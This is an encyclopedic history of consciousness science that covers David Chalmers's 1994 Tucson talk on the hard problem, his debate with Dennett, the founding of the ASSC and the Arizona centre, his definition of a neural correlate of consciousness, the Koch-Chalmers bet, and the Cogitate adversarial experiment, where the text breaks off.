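# David Chalmers and the founding of consciousness science: the Tucson conferences and the ASSC

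## Consciousness research before 1994 and Chalmers's talk in Tucson

David Chalmers (born 1966) is an Australian philosopher who named the "hard problem of consciousness", the problem of explaining why the workings of a brain come with subjective experience at all. He presented it in April 1994, in a half-hour talk at a conference at the University of Arizona in Tucson. The conference grew into a long-running series, and Chalmers directed the Arizona centre that ran it from 1999 to 2004. He also helped to found the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness (ASSC), an academic society that holds annual meetings, after the 1994 talk.

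The word "consciousness" has several uses. People call an organism conscious when it is awake, and a mental state conscious when the person who has it can report it. The hard problem concerns phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. A mental state is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be in it, a phrase philosophers take from Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay "What is it like to be a bat?" Feeling pain, smelling mothballs and seeing a red surface are examples.

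### The field before 1994

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists avoided the subject of consciousness. Behaviourists studied outward behaviour and disallowed talk of inner mental processes, and the prevailing view was that consciousness was too subjective for an objective science. Cognitive science later brought inner processes back, but consciousness remained "fit only for late-night discussion over drinks", as Chalmers wrote in *The Puzzle of Conscious Experience* (1995), an article for *Scientific American*. Chalmers helped to found the field and so had reason to portray the earlier period unfavourably, but Steve Potter, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) who attended the 1994 meeting and had no such stake, also wrote of a "taboo subject". His review, *Toward a Scientific Basis for Consciousness* (1994), went out on an e-mail list five days after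 the meeting closed.

The taboo on studying consciousness was already weakening before 1994. In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars published *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, which introduced global workspace theory. Baars described the mind as many specialised, nonconscious processors that share a kind of blackboard. In his theory, a content becomes conscious when it reaches the blackboard, where it is available to all the processors. In 1989 the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose each published a book relevant to consciousness. In 1991 the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* described many independent brain processes that together produce a coherent response, with no single place where everything comes together.

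The experimental programme came from Francis Crick, who had co-discovered the structure of DNA, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch. In 1990 they called on scientists to look for the neural activity that goes with consciousness, later known as its neural correlate, and to build a theory on it as geneticists had built on DNA. Groups of neurons in the cortex sometimes fire in step at around 40 cycles per second, and Crick and Koch proposed this synchrony as the correlate. They suggested that it binds together the features of one object, such as its colour and shape, which the brain processes separately. The Center for Consciousness Studies, the Arizona centre that Chalmers later directed, credits the revival to books of the late 1980s by Crick, Edelman and Penrose. Crick's book, *The Astonishing Hypothesis*, did not appear until 1994, so his earlier influence must have come through his work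 with Koch.

Koch, a leading experimenter, openly acknowledged that the programme set aside the hardest questions. "Let's first forget about the really difficult aspects, like subjective feelings," he told *Discover* magazine in 1992, because they might have no scientific solution. For practical reasons, he had already made the distinction that Chalmers drew two years later.

### The first Tucson meeting

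The conference, titled "Toward a Scientific Basis for Consciousness", ran from 12 to 17 April 1994. The Arizona centre describes it as the first interdisciplinary, international conference of its kind, although the First International Conference for the Study of Consciousness within Science had met in San Francisco in February 1990. The listed speakers at that earlier meeting included the Nobel laureates John Eccles, George Wald and Roger Sperry.

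Four people at the University of Arizona are usually credited with organising the Tucson meeting: the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, the psychologist Alfred Kaszniak, the mathematician Alwyn Scott, and Jim Laukes of the university's extension arm. The official programme, which Patrick Wilken circulated that March as *Tucson Conference Information* (1994), names a fifth organiser, the physician Gordon Olson, and lists Chalmers only as a speaker. Hameroff, Kaszniak and Scott (1996), not Chalmers, edited the proceedings, *Toward a science of consciousness*.

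Potter estimated that about 300 people came. The programme included talks on patients with blindsight, split brains and Alzheimer's disease, and Benjamin Libet spoke on the timing of conscious and unconscious brain functions. But 12 of the 46 talks were in sessions on quantum theory or on mechanisms smaller than the neuron, Hameroff's speciality. The science journalist John Horgan attended and described the range of talks in *Flashback* (2016), an abridged chapter from a book he published in 1999. Hameroff welcomed the crowd by comparing it to Woodstock. Koch presented the 40-hertz hypothesis but admitted that the evidence was tenuous and was clearest in anaesthetised cats. The neurobiologist Walter Freeman appealed to chaos theory. Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem that no rule-based system could account for mathematical insight. Andrew Weil, an authority on alternative medicine, said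 he had smoked dried toad venom with a friend and shared the friend's hallucinations.

Horgan thought that even the respectable lectures sounded slightly off. Potter found a few talks and posters "flaky" but judged that most dealt with testable hypotheses. He also regretted the absence of Dennett, Crick, the philosopher John Searle and several others, who included the best-known opponents of Chalmers's view.

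Chalmers was then a postdoctoral fellow at Washington University in St. Louis. According to RealClearBooks' *Who Is Thinking?* (2026), he had submitted an abstract hoping to present a poster. The organisers gave him a talk instead, and by March the programme listed him third on the first full morning, after the philosophers Owen Flanagan and Alvin Goldman, under the title "On explaining consciousness scientifically: choices and challenges".

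### The argument

Chalmers published the argument in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995). Horgan's summary of the talk agrees with the paper on every main point. But Horgan's chapter came after the paper, and one of its quotations from Chalmers matches the paper almost word for word, so the agreement is slightly weaker evidence that his summary is accurate.

Chalmers begins by dividing the problems of consciousness into "easy" and "hard" ones. The easy ones are to explain how a system discriminates stimuli and reacts to them, integrates information, reports its own states, focuses attention, controls its behaviour, and passes between sleep and waking. He expects the details to take a century or two of difficult work. He calls these problems easy because each concerns a function, by which he means any causal role in producing behaviour, and science knows how to explain a function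 by finding the mechanism that performs it. For example, biologists explained the gene by showing how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on. Someone who accepted that explanation but still asked what makes the DNA a gene would have misunderstood the word "gene".

Chalmers argues that even a complete explanation of the functions associated with experience would not explain experience itself. If scientists had explained every one of these functions, a person could still ask why experience accompanies them, and the question would not rest on a misunderstanding.

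When someone looks at a red surface and says "red", light reaches the retina, the visual system analyses it along three axes and assigns it to a category, and the result reaches the systems that control speech and action. A neuroscientist who found the mechanism behind each step would have explained everything the person does. Chalmers asks why the process also brings a sensation of vivid red, when it might have gone on "in the dark". In his magazine article he made the same point with a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a neuroscientist of the future, knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She can say exactly how brains discriminate colours but does not know what it is like to see red.

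Chalmers then applied the argument to the theories of the day. Even if 40-hertz oscillations bind colour to shape, he argued, that does not explain why anyone experiences the result. Nor does the wide availability of a content in Baars's workspace explain why it feels like anything. He thought that theories based on chaos or quantum mechanics did no better, including the proposals of Hameroff, the conference's chief organiser. The word "choices" in his title probably refers to the paper's list of strategies open to researchers. They can explain something else, deny that experience exists, claim to have explained it in full, explain only its structure, or look for the brain processes that underlie it. He called the last strategy reasonable but incomplete, so he was not arguing against Crick and Koch's programme.

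Chalmers's argument depends heavily on the premise that any physical process could conceivably take place without experience. He infers that physical facts do not entail facts about experience. Many materialists accept the premise but reject the inference. They accept a gap between physical concepts and the concepts people use for their own experience, but hold that both refer to the same physical thing. Chalmers replied in a footnote that this view relies on a mistake about necessity, and that it still leaves the explanatory gap open.

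### Information and the thermostat

Flanagan had coined the word "mysterian" for those who doubt that anyone can solve the problem, and Horgan, who was listening, at first took Chalmers for one. But Chalmers went on to propose a solution. Physicists take mass and charge as basic and find the laws that govern them. When nineteenth-century physicists could not reduce electromagnetism to mechanics, they added charge to the basic properties. Chalmers suggested treating experience the same way, with "psychophysical" laws to connect it to physical processes. He called the view naturalistic dualism.

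Chalmers's candidate for the basic law concerned information, which he defined, roughly following the mathematician Claude Shannon, as a set of possible states with a structure of differences between them. A physical system embodies information when differences between its states lead to different effects along some causal pathway. Chalmers noticed that experience and physical processing can share the same structure. For example, the colours people experience vary along three dimensions (hue, saturation and intensity), and the visual system also encodes colour along three dimensions. He proposed that at least some information has both a physical and a phenomenal aspect.

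Information is everywhere, and even a thermostat embodies a little. If all information has a phenomenal aspect, then a thermostat has some extremely simple experience. Horgan reports that Chalmers raised this as a question in Tucson and answered yes in later writings. The two articles of 1995 are more guarded. They allow for a law under which only some kinds of information have an experiential side, and *Facing Up* calls the matter "very much an open question".

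Koch was unimpressed. He asked why Chalmers didn't just say that the Holy Ghost comes down and makes the brain conscious. When Chalmers brought up the thermostat, Koch blurted out, "How do I even know you're conscious?" The Holy Ghost remark implies that positing a new basic property renames the mystery without explaining it. Chalmers could answer that every fundamental theory leaves something unexplained, but Maxwell's use of charge was justified because it predicted measurements, and the information proposal predicted none. Koch's other question was about evidence, and Chalmers largely agreed with him on that. He wrote that because nobody can observe another's experience, theories of consciousness will always be more speculative than other theories, and researchers will have to judge them partly by simplicity and by how well they fit people's reports and the researchers' own experience.

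### Dennett's reply

In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness* (1996), Dennett attacked an earlier step in the argument by denying that the hard problem exists. He imagined a vitalist, a believer in a special life force, who tells biologists that reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair are the easy problems of life, and that life itself is the hard one. The vitalist fails to see that solving all the easy problems solves the hard one too. Dennett then listed what struck him about his own consciousness, including his delight and dismay, his forebodings, and the way a vivid memory could move him to tears. He held that all of it consists of functions or dispositions to perform them. "Subtract them away, and nothing is left" except a conviction, in some people, of an indescribable residue. He compared making experience a basic feature of the world to "cutism", the proposal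 that physicists should add cuteness to mass and charge because some things are plainly cute. He said that physicists had independent evidence for their basic categories and that Chalmers lacked such evidence for treating experience as basic.

Chalmers answered Dennett in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997). He wrote that vitalists doubted whether a physical system could perform the functions of life but never asked why life accompanies those functions, so Dennett had to imagine a vitalist who did. Neither man quoted a real vitalist on the point. Chalmers replied to the demand for independent evidence by saying that experience is itself the thing to explain, not something he postulates to explain something else. He also found Dennett's inventory incomplete because it left out the visual field and the felt quality of emotion. He argued that even if nothing remained once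 the functions were gone, experience would not therefore be the same as function. Similarly, a colour without its hue may not be worth calling a colour, but colour also has saturation and brightness.

The hue analogy weakens Dennett's subtraction argument, which shows at most that experience depends on function. But the analogy does not establish that there is anything beyond function to explain, as Chalmers conceded. He wrote that there would be "some justice" in the complaint that his own arguments take experience for granted from the start. He replied that most people start there too. In informal surveys, large majorities said that something more than functions needs explaining, even at Tufts, Dennett's own university. Such surveys can show that the intuition is common but not that it is correct, and a follower of Dennett would want to explain the intuition as one more thing that brains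 produce. Neither philosopher persuaded the other, and Dennett was still calling the hard problem "a theorist's illusion" in a 2001 paper in *Cognition*.

### How the phrase caught on

The idea behind the hard problem was old, and Chalmers has never claimed otherwise. His lecture slides, *The Hard Problem of Consciousness*, quote Leibniz, who in 1714 imagined walking into a thinking machine as one would walk into a mill and finding only parts that push one another. *Facing Up* cites Nagel for the subjective character of experience and Joseph Levine, who in 1983 had named the "explanatory gap" between physical processes and experience. In 1997, Chalmers said his paper had contributed "a catchy name", a minor reformulation of familiar points, and a particular way of dealing with them.

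Hameroff gave the most dramatic account of the talk, and one of the latest, in the University of Arizona's *Exploring the Science and Mysteries of Consciousness* (2020). He remembered two boring lectures and a restless audience, and then Chalmers with shoulder-length hair, "strutting like Mick Jagger". "The audience buzzed," he said. Hameroff was an organiser recalling the founding moment of his own conference series 26 years later.

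Potter's review, written within days of the conference, is much less enthusiastic. He praised an "excellent wrap-up" by Chalmers, possibly a contribution to the closing discussion on the Sunday, and quoted a joke from it: consciousness is mysterious, quantum mechanics is mysterious, so perhaps the two mysteries are one. (Horgan attributes a very similar line to Koch.) Potter did not mention the hard problem. Horgan (1994) covered the meeting for *Scientific American* that July, but his description of people clustering around Chalmers for the rest of the week comes from the 1999 chapter. *David Chalmers*, a winter 1997 profile in the UCSC Review, describes his arguments as "galvanizing" the audience. The Review is the magazine of the University of California, Santa Cruz, where Chalmers taught after the conference, so it might be expected to praise him.

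Chalmers's talk probably went over well, since Horgan, who was there and disliked the theory, called the talk "a great success". It is much less certain that the phrase "hard problem" caught on with the audience. Its spread in print is easier to document. *Facing Up* drew 26 commentaries in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, from Crick and Koch, Baars, Dennett, Penrose and others, and MIT Press collected the exchange as a book. In the interview that became *How Dave Chalmers Invented the "Hard Problem"* (2015), Chalmers told Horgan that he had never expected the phrase to "blow up" as it did.

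## Founding the ASSC and directing the Arizona centre, 1994 to 2004

The 1994 Tucson meeting had no permanent organisation behind it. Over the next four years, researchers set up an academic society (the ASSC) and a research centre at the University of Arizona. Chalmers held posts in both, but others did much of the work of founding them.

### The founding of the ASSC

The ASSC's *About Us* page gives 1994 as the society's founding year. The society held a brief inaugural session in Los Angeles in November 1995, during a conference of the Psychonomic Society, an association of experimental psychologists. The first executive board, formed in 1996, consisted of Bernard Baars, William Banks, Stanley Klein, Thomas Metzinger, Chalmers and Patrick Wilken. The first full conference followed in June 1997 at the Claremont Colleges in California.

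The 1994 date is the least secure of these, because the society does not say what happened that year. Its account of its early years is also imprecise about the journal *Psyche*. The society lists *Psyche* as its official publication only from 2007 to 2010, but the journal was already described as one of two ASSC journals in an April 1997 announcement. Perhaps the founders agreed in 1994 to start a society but did not get it running until 1997.

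Lists of the founders also differ. A longer list of nine adds George Buckner, Bruce Mangan and the philosopher David Rosenthal to the six board members, and places the founding in Berkeley. Chalmers is on both lists, so it is fair to call him a co-founder, but neither singles him out.

Wilken and Baars have at least as good a claim. Wilken, then at Monash University in Australia, founded *Psyche* with Kevin Korb in 1992 and edited it until 2004. He had circulated the Tucson programme on its e-mail list in March 1994, so he was already in touch with many of the people a society would need. By January 1997 he was signing himself the ASSC's secretary and was the contact for anyone who wanted to join or submit a paper. He was executive director from 2002 to 2006. Baars was the first president. In October 1997 he and Katherine McGovern led an online seminar on global workspace theory, ASSC's *Consciousness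 and Self in the Brain* (1997). It was the second in a series that the society ran by e-mail and on its website.

Chalmers's *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as chair of the ASSC's board of directors from 1997 to 2003 and as a member of its executive committee from 1997 to 2006. The society's list, *Past Leadership*, has him on the board from 1997 to 2005 but does not record who chaired it. He also sat on the steering committees of the six annual conferences from 1998 to 2003. Banks, Metzinger and Wilken organised the first one.

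### Tucson in 1996 and Claremont in 1997

The Tucson organisers held their second meeting in April 1996, between the society's inaugural session and its first conference. Times Higher Education's *Great minds, hard problem* (1996) put the crowd at 1,500, five times Potter's estimate for 1994. That figure may be too high, since the organisers of the 2012 meeting expected only a little over 700 people. Hameroff was again the main organiser. Chalmers was now on the scientific programme committee and gave a talk, *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, about the conceptual foundations of the brain research.

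The reporter heard talks on quantum mechanics, human vision, the crisis in American medical care and the discernment of parrots. Daniel Hillis, who had founded the computer company Thinking Machines, argued that a large enough machine, such as the Internet, might be conscious, while Jaron Lanier, who had played the piano at the opening ceremony, argued that no machine could be. The ideas were of "highly variable quality", but nobody was shouted down. About half of the talk, on stage and in the bar, concerned the hard problem. This is better evidence that Chalmers's phrase had caught on than any recollection of 1994. Many speakers mentioned the problem only to deny that it was hard or that it existed. The philosopher Patricia Churchland pointed out that people had once thought the composition of the stars unknowable. The reporter enjoyed the meeting more when the discussion moved on to other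 subjects.

The ASSC planned its first conference around the question of what implicit cognition tells us about consciousness. Implicit cognition is mental processing without awareness. In blindsight, for example, people with damage to the visual cortex can respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. The topic suits experimenters because it lets them compare a process with and without consciousness. In the call for papers, *First Annual conference for the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness*, Wilken (1997) promised to select papers for "quality and suitability", whether or not the author belonged to the society. Each person could present one paper, in a strictly timed half-hour that included five minutes of discussion.

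In April 1997, *ASSC Conference* (Wilken, 1997) listed twelve plenary talks, nearly all on memory, perception or the brain. One was about whether monkeys have blindsight, and another was about using implicit measures to study unconscious prejudice. Chalmers was on the January list of speakers but was not among the plenary speakers in April. He still spoke at Claremont, on the philosophical assumptions hidden in research on implicit cognition.

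A reviewer who attended both the Tucson and Claremont meetings found Claremont more intimate and less eclectic, perhaps less exciting but perhaps also better for serious scientific exchange. Both meetings had programme committees, so the difference probably had more to do with how wide a range of talks the organisers wanted than with whether they screened them. The meetings drew on overlapping communities, and Churchland and Chalmers spoke at both.

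### The Arizona centre

While the ASSC was organising, Hameroff, Kaszniak and Scott obtained money for a permanent centre in Tucson from the Fetzer Institute, a private foundation in Michigan. The Center for Consciousness Studies dates its founding to 1997. Fetzer Franklin Fund's *Stuart Hameroff*, a profile that came from the university, gives 1998 and puts the grant at 1.4 million dollars. A notice from the time, University of Arizona's *Can Neuroscience Explain Consciousness?* (1997), partly explains the discrepancy. In October 1997 a group calling itself "Consciousness Studies at The University of Arizona" held a symposium in New Orleans with Fetzer's support. Fetzer was therefore already funding the group, even if the centre did not yet have its later name.

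A later staff page of the Center for Consciousness Studies calls Chalmers a co-founder. This is doubtful, because he was teaching at Santa Cruz until the end of 1998, the centre's history names three other founders, and he does not claim the title in his CV. The description may reflect his part in building up the centre after he arrived.

Kaszniak was the first director and Chalmers the second. The usual dates for Chalmers's term, 1999 to 2004, come from the centre, but Chalmers lists himself as associate director from 1999 to 2001 and director from 2002 to 2004. His dates are more likely to be right, since he had no reason to shorten his own term. They also fit his growing role in the Tucson conferences. He served on the programme committee in 1998, co-chaired it in 2000, and chaired it alone in 2002 and 2004. He also replaced Scott as co-editor, with Hameroff and Kaszniak, of the third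 volume of proceedings, which MIT Press published in 2000. Chalmers lists a Fetzer grant of 1.5 million dollars to the centre under 1999, which could be a renewal or the original award with a different date and sum.

Besides running conferences, the centre used Fetzer money for small research grants. By 2000 the University of Arizona was inviting applications for a third round and reporting many more good proposals than it could fund. The centre's early advisers overlapped closely with the ASSC. Of the 17 people the Center for Consciousness Studies lists on the external committee, six served as president of the ASSC between 1998 and 2008, including Koch and the blindsight researcher Lawrence Weiskrantz. The committee also included Charles Tart of the Institute for Transpersonal Psychology and Marilyn Schlitz of the Institute of Noetic Sciences, whose fields include mystical and paranormal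 experience. Andrew Weil, who had talked about his toad venom to the 1994 audience, sat on the internal committee.

### Defining a neural correlate of consciousness

Chalmers's main contribution to experimental research came through the ASSC. The society held its second conference in Bremen, Germany, in June 1998, with Metzinger as main organiser and Chalmers on the committee. (Chalmers and Koch also made a bet there about the search for the neural correlate.) The conference programme, ASSC's *Neural Correlates of Consciousness* (1998), described neural correlates as brain systems that "correlate directly with states of conscious experience". In a twenty-minute talk at a symposium on foundations, Chalmers asked what that phrase meant.

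He had good reason to ask. Researchers had by then proposed 40-hertz oscillations, parts of the thalamus, certain neurons in the temporal lobe and many other candidates, and it was not clear that they were all looking for the same thing. In the published version, Chalmers (2000), in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, arrived at a definition that comes to this. A neural system N is a neural correlate of consciousness if there is a mapping f from states of N to states of consciousness such that:

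- whenever N is in a state n, under conditions C, the subject is in the conscious state f(n);
- no smaller part of N would do the same job.

The mapping allows for different kinds of correlate. One system might track whether a person is conscious, and another whether the person is awake or dreaming. Most experimenters want a third kind, which tracks the contents of consciousness, such as seeing a horizontal line. Chalmers required this third kind of system to represent a horizontal line when the person experiences one, not just to be regularly paired with the experience. Researchers can then predict experiences they have not yet tested, which they could not do from an arbitrary pairing.

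The state of N has to be sufficient for the experience, but it does not have to be necessary. If two separate systems could each produce pain, neither would be necessary, and a definition that required necessity would rule out both. Sufficiency alone is too weak because the state of the whole brain is sufficient for any experience a person has. The second condition therefore excludes everything that makes no difference to the experience.

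The phrase "under conditions C" limits the cases in which the correlation has to hold. Nobody expects a piece of cortex to have experiences if a surgeon cuts it out and keeps it active in a jar, so no small system is sufficient for experience in every situation. If Chalmers had allowed only normal brains looking at normal scenes, the retina might have counted as a correlate, since in everyday life its activity also matches what people see. He settled on normally functioning brains, but allowed unusual inputs and limited electrical or magnetic stimulation.

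His main example was a series of experiments on binocular rivalry by the neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis and colleagues. If one eye sees horizontal stripes and the other vertical stripes, a person usually sees first one pattern and then the other, although neither image changes. Logothetis trained monkeys to press different bars for different patterns and recorded from single neurons while the monkeys signalled what they were seeing. In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, many cells that respond to vertical stripes kept firing while the monkey signalled horizontal. In the inferior temporal cortex, several stages further on, almost all the relevant "horizontal" cells fired and almost none of the "vertical" ones did, and the firing changed when the monkey changed its answer.

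Both areas would have passed the test in everyday viewing, but rivalry, an unusual input, separates them. The primary visual cortex can be in much the same state while the monkey sees different things, so its state does not seem sufficient for either experience. The inferior temporal cortex remains a candidate, but the experiment does not show that it is minimal, and the real correlate could still lie further along the pathway. Chalmers suggested testing this second possibility by stimulating the next area along. If the experience occurred without the usual activity in the inferior temporal cortex, the inferior temporal cortex would be ruled out.

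The choice of conditions also limited what researchers could conclude from brain damage, which many of them used as evidence. A patient known as D.F., for example, could not identify the orientation of a slot but could post an envelope through it. The psychologists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale took cases like this as evidence that visual consciousness depends on only one of the two main visual pathways. Chalmers objected that damage can change the brain's organisation. An area might support consciousness in a healthy brain but stop doing so after surgery or a stroke removed something it relied on. He accepted lesions as indirect evidence but warned against treating them as a test. This restriction leaves a gap in the definition, as he partly acknowledged, because two areas might always be active together in healthy brains and separately only after damage.

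Owen and Guta (2019), in *Physically Sufficient Neural Mechanisms of Consciousness*, still called the definition the most influential one available, though they thought that "sufficient" could mean several things with different implications. Fink (2016), in *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"*, described it as widely accepted but argued that it was unsatisfactory. Crick and Koch had started the search, and the Bremen organisers had supplied a first wording. Chalmers made the idea precise enough for people to see which experiments bore on it.

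### Science without a solution to the hard problem

In 1995 Chalmers called the search for correlates reasonable but incomplete. He later set out the wider science it could belong to, first in a short article for the Arizona centre's bulletin, *First-Person Methods in the Science of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 1999), and then at length in a neuroscience handbook chapter, *How Can We Construct a Science of Consciousness?* (Chalmers, 2004).

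The chapter distinguishes third-person data, which concern behaviour and brain processes that anyone with the right equipment can observe, from first-person data, which concern experience. When someone listens to music, the sound, the activity in the auditory cortex and the listener's remarks are all third-person data. What the music is like for the listener is a first-person datum. Chalmers recast his earlier argument in these terms. He argued that third-person data always concern the structure of physical systems and how they change, and that such facts can explain only more facts of the same sort, so third-person data cannot fully explain first-person data.

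A reader who sided with Dennett in 1996 would reject this version too, but Chalmers's practical proposal does not depend on it. Even if brain data cannot explain experience, the two vary together, and scientists can study how. They can compare conscious with unconscious perception, describe the contents of experience in detail, and look for neural correlates. Later they can replace scattered correlations with general principles and eventually, he hoped, with a few simple laws that apply to any conscious being. Dualists could interpret those laws as links between two different things, and materialists as evidence that the two are one. Researchers could meanwhile treat them as correlations and continue their work, as most already did.

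All of this depends on finding out what people experience, usually by asking them. Their answers may be wrong, because people struggle to describe what lies outside the focus of their attention, and attending to it may change it. In the nineteenth century, introspectionist psychologists had tried something similar by training observers to report on their own minds, but the programme collapsed when rival schools could not agree on what the observers had found.

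Chalmers accepted that reports are fallible, and that training observers can teach them to see what a theory predicts, but he argued that researchers should believe a report unless they have a positive reason to doubt it. He compared this to the way physicists assume without proof that there is an external world and that perception is a guide to it. He also pointed out that modern researchers, unlike the introspectionists, can use behavioural and brain data to work out when reports are reliable. They seldom need to do this for simple questions, such as whether a person sees red in the middle of the visual field.

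The comparison with physics is limited. A physicist who doubts an observation can ask a colleague to repeat it or use a different instrument, but no instrument detects experience directly. A behavioural test can show that a report is inconsistent or easily swayed, but researchers first need some reports they trust in order to know what the test measures. Chalmers had conceded something close to this in the Bremen paper, writing that no experiment can test the ultimate criteria for ascribing consciousness, because researchers need those criteria to interpret the experiment. Animal studies require more assumptions. Researchers who use Logothetis's results have to assume that monkeys are conscious and that they consciously see whatever they can use to choose a bar. Chalmers found that reasonable for monkeys but thought it would be very difficult to draw such conclusions about insects.

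Dennett handled reports differently, using a method he called heterophenomenology. The scientist records what subjects sincerely say about their experience and treats it as evidence of what they believe, without assuming that the beliefs are true, and then has to explain why they hold them. Chalmers thought this left out the experience itself. The disagreement makes little difference in the laboratory, since both men would have run the rivalry experiment the same way and recorded the same bar presses.

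## The two conference series since 2004

After 2004 the ASSC and the Tucson conferences diverged. ASSC members turned increasingly to experiments that tested competing theories against each other. The Tucson meetings, run by Hameroff, stayed open to almost any approach.

### The ASSC and its journal

Chalmers was president of the ASSC in 2014. The president changes every year, so the office reflects his standing in the field more than any power over it. He is the fifth philosopher among the first 18 presidents on the ASSC's list, and Dennett held the post in 2006.

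In 2015 Oxford University Press launched *Neuroscience of Consciousness* in official partnership with the society. In their opening *Editorial*, Seth, He and Hohwy (2015) dated the rebirth of the science to Crick and Koch's 1990 paper and did not mention Tucson. Like Chalmers in 2004, they described the field's main strategy as connecting third-person with first-person data. But they set aside his hard problem, saying that researchers did not, for now, need to explain why consciousness exists. They noted that physicists have learned a great deal about the universe without explaining why there is one.

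By then the field had too many theories. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* cites a 2022 review that listed 22 theories based on the biology of the brain, and a looser 2024 count of more than 200. Experiments were not reducing the number. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) describes how Itay Yaron, a doctoral student at Tel Aviv University, surveyed more than 400 experiments and could largely predict which theory each one would support from its design alone.

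### The bet between Koch and Chalmers

Koch had expected faster progress. Late one night in June 1998, in a bar during the ASSC's Bremen conference, he bet Chalmers a case of fine wine that within 25 years someone would find a specific signature of consciousness in the brain. Both men later forgot the exact terms. The journalist Per Snaprud, who had interviewed Chalmers a few hours after the bet, found his recording of the interview and published the terms in New Scientist (2018). On the tape, Chalmers describes the signature as "a small set of neurons characterised by a small list of intrinsic properties", probably fewer than ten. An intrinsic property belongs to the neuron itself, such as its firing pattern or the genes that regulate its chemistry.

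The wording mattered because Koch had changed his mind about where to look. By 2018 he supported integrated information theory (IIT), which ties consciousness to how neurons are connected, and he suggested that the connections in the back of the cortex could count as the intrinsic properties. Chalmers objected that these were properties of a network. Koch agreed that a "magical" property inside particular neurons was unlikely, but he still hoped for a discovery in the remaining five years.

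Koch and Chalmers settled the bet on stage at New York University on 23 June 2023, during the ASSC's 26th annual meeting. Horgan, who had watched them argue in Tucson in 1994, reported in Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled* that the evidence for a neural signature had to be "clear" for Koch to win. "It's clear that things are not clear," Chalmers said, and Koch conceded. Horgan's version of the terms does not mention a small set of neurons, so Koch lost on easier terms than the ones on the tape. The New York Times (2023) reported that Koch gave Chalmers a 1978 Madeira from a box of wine and offered a new bet, double or nothing, on finding a brain marker of consciousness by 2048. Chalmers accepted, saying he hoped to lose but suspected he would win.

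The bet was about finding a correlate of consciousness, not about solving the hard problem. Chalmers told New Scientist that finding a correlate is different from finding an explanation.

### What the two theories claim

On the same evening, researchers presented the first results of a contest between two leading theories. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) had set out each theory's claims beforehand in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*.

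Global neuronal workspace theory is the brain-based version of Baars's theory, developed chiefly by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene. About a quarter of a second after a picture appears, its signal may cross a threshold and set off an "ignition", a sudden burst of activity in a network of neurons with long-range connections. Many of these neurons are in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The network then amplifies and broadcasts the content, which makes it conscious.

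In this theory, ignition is an update. If the picture stays the same, the network does not have to keep firing, because temporary changes in the connections between neurons can store the content. When the picture disappears, the person's view of the world changes again, so there should be a second, brief ignition.

IIT, the work of the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, starts from experience instead of the brain. Tononi holds that every experience has five essential properties:

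- It exists for the subject who has it.
- It has a structure.
- It is specific, so it differs from other possible experiences.
- It is unified and cannot be reduced to independent parts.
- It is definite, with some contents and not others.

He then looks for a physical system with matching properties. The system must affect itself, and its causes and effects must form a specific, unified whole. In principle, a researcher could work out these causes and effects by putting the system into every possible state and recording how likely each next state is. Phi measures how far the resulting cause-and-effect structure cannot be reduced to the structures of the system's separate parts. IIT identifies an experience with the structure that has the most phi, and each element of the experience with an element of the structure.

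The theory explains why a person can lose the cerebellum to a stroke or tumour without much effect on consciousness, even though it contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. The cerebellum's modules work largely independently, so its phi is low. But IIT also implies that a simple grid of logic gates could be highly conscious. At a 2015 workshop in New York, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that by the theory's own mathematics, a compact disc player running error-correction codes could be far more conscious than a person. A critic can take this as a refutation, though a supporter can reply that intuitions about which machines are conscious are not evidence.

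Nobody can calculate phi for a human brain, so experiments have to test IIT indirectly. Supporters of IIT infer from the brain's anatomy that phi is highest in a "hot zone" towards the back of the cortex. They expect activity there to last as long as the experience does, whereas Dehaene expects short bursts of activity at the front.

### The Cogitate experiment

In March 2018 Koch and Dawid Potgieter of the Templeton World Charity Foundation held a workshop in Seattle to plan an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories design a study together and agree beforehand which results would count against each theory. The foundation later funded the work. The 14 participants included Dehaene, Tononi and Chalmers. They also tried to include higher-order theories, which hold that a state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in it, but could not derive predictions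 that differed enough from those of Dehaene's theory.

ARC-COGITATE's web page for the finished paper lists Chalmers as one of nine people who conceived the experiment and developed the predictions. He also helped to refine the design. The page does not list him among those who obtained the funding or collected or analysed the data. The psychologists Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts led the project.

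Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They tested 256 people with three methods. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), used with 120 people, tracks blood flow and shows fairly precisely where brain activity occurs. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), used with 102, detects the brain's magnetic fields and shows when activity occurs. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls, which record both location and timing well. The researchers used a third of the usable fMRI and MEG data to tune their methods and tested the predictions on the remainder. The main results come from 73 fMRI participants, 65 MEG participants and about 30 patients.

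Participants saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like symbols, one at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block of trials they looked for two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object. This made other faces and objects relevant to the task and letters and symbols irrelevant. In other blocks this was reversed. The researchers could therefore separate brain activity related to seeing a picture from activity related to the task.

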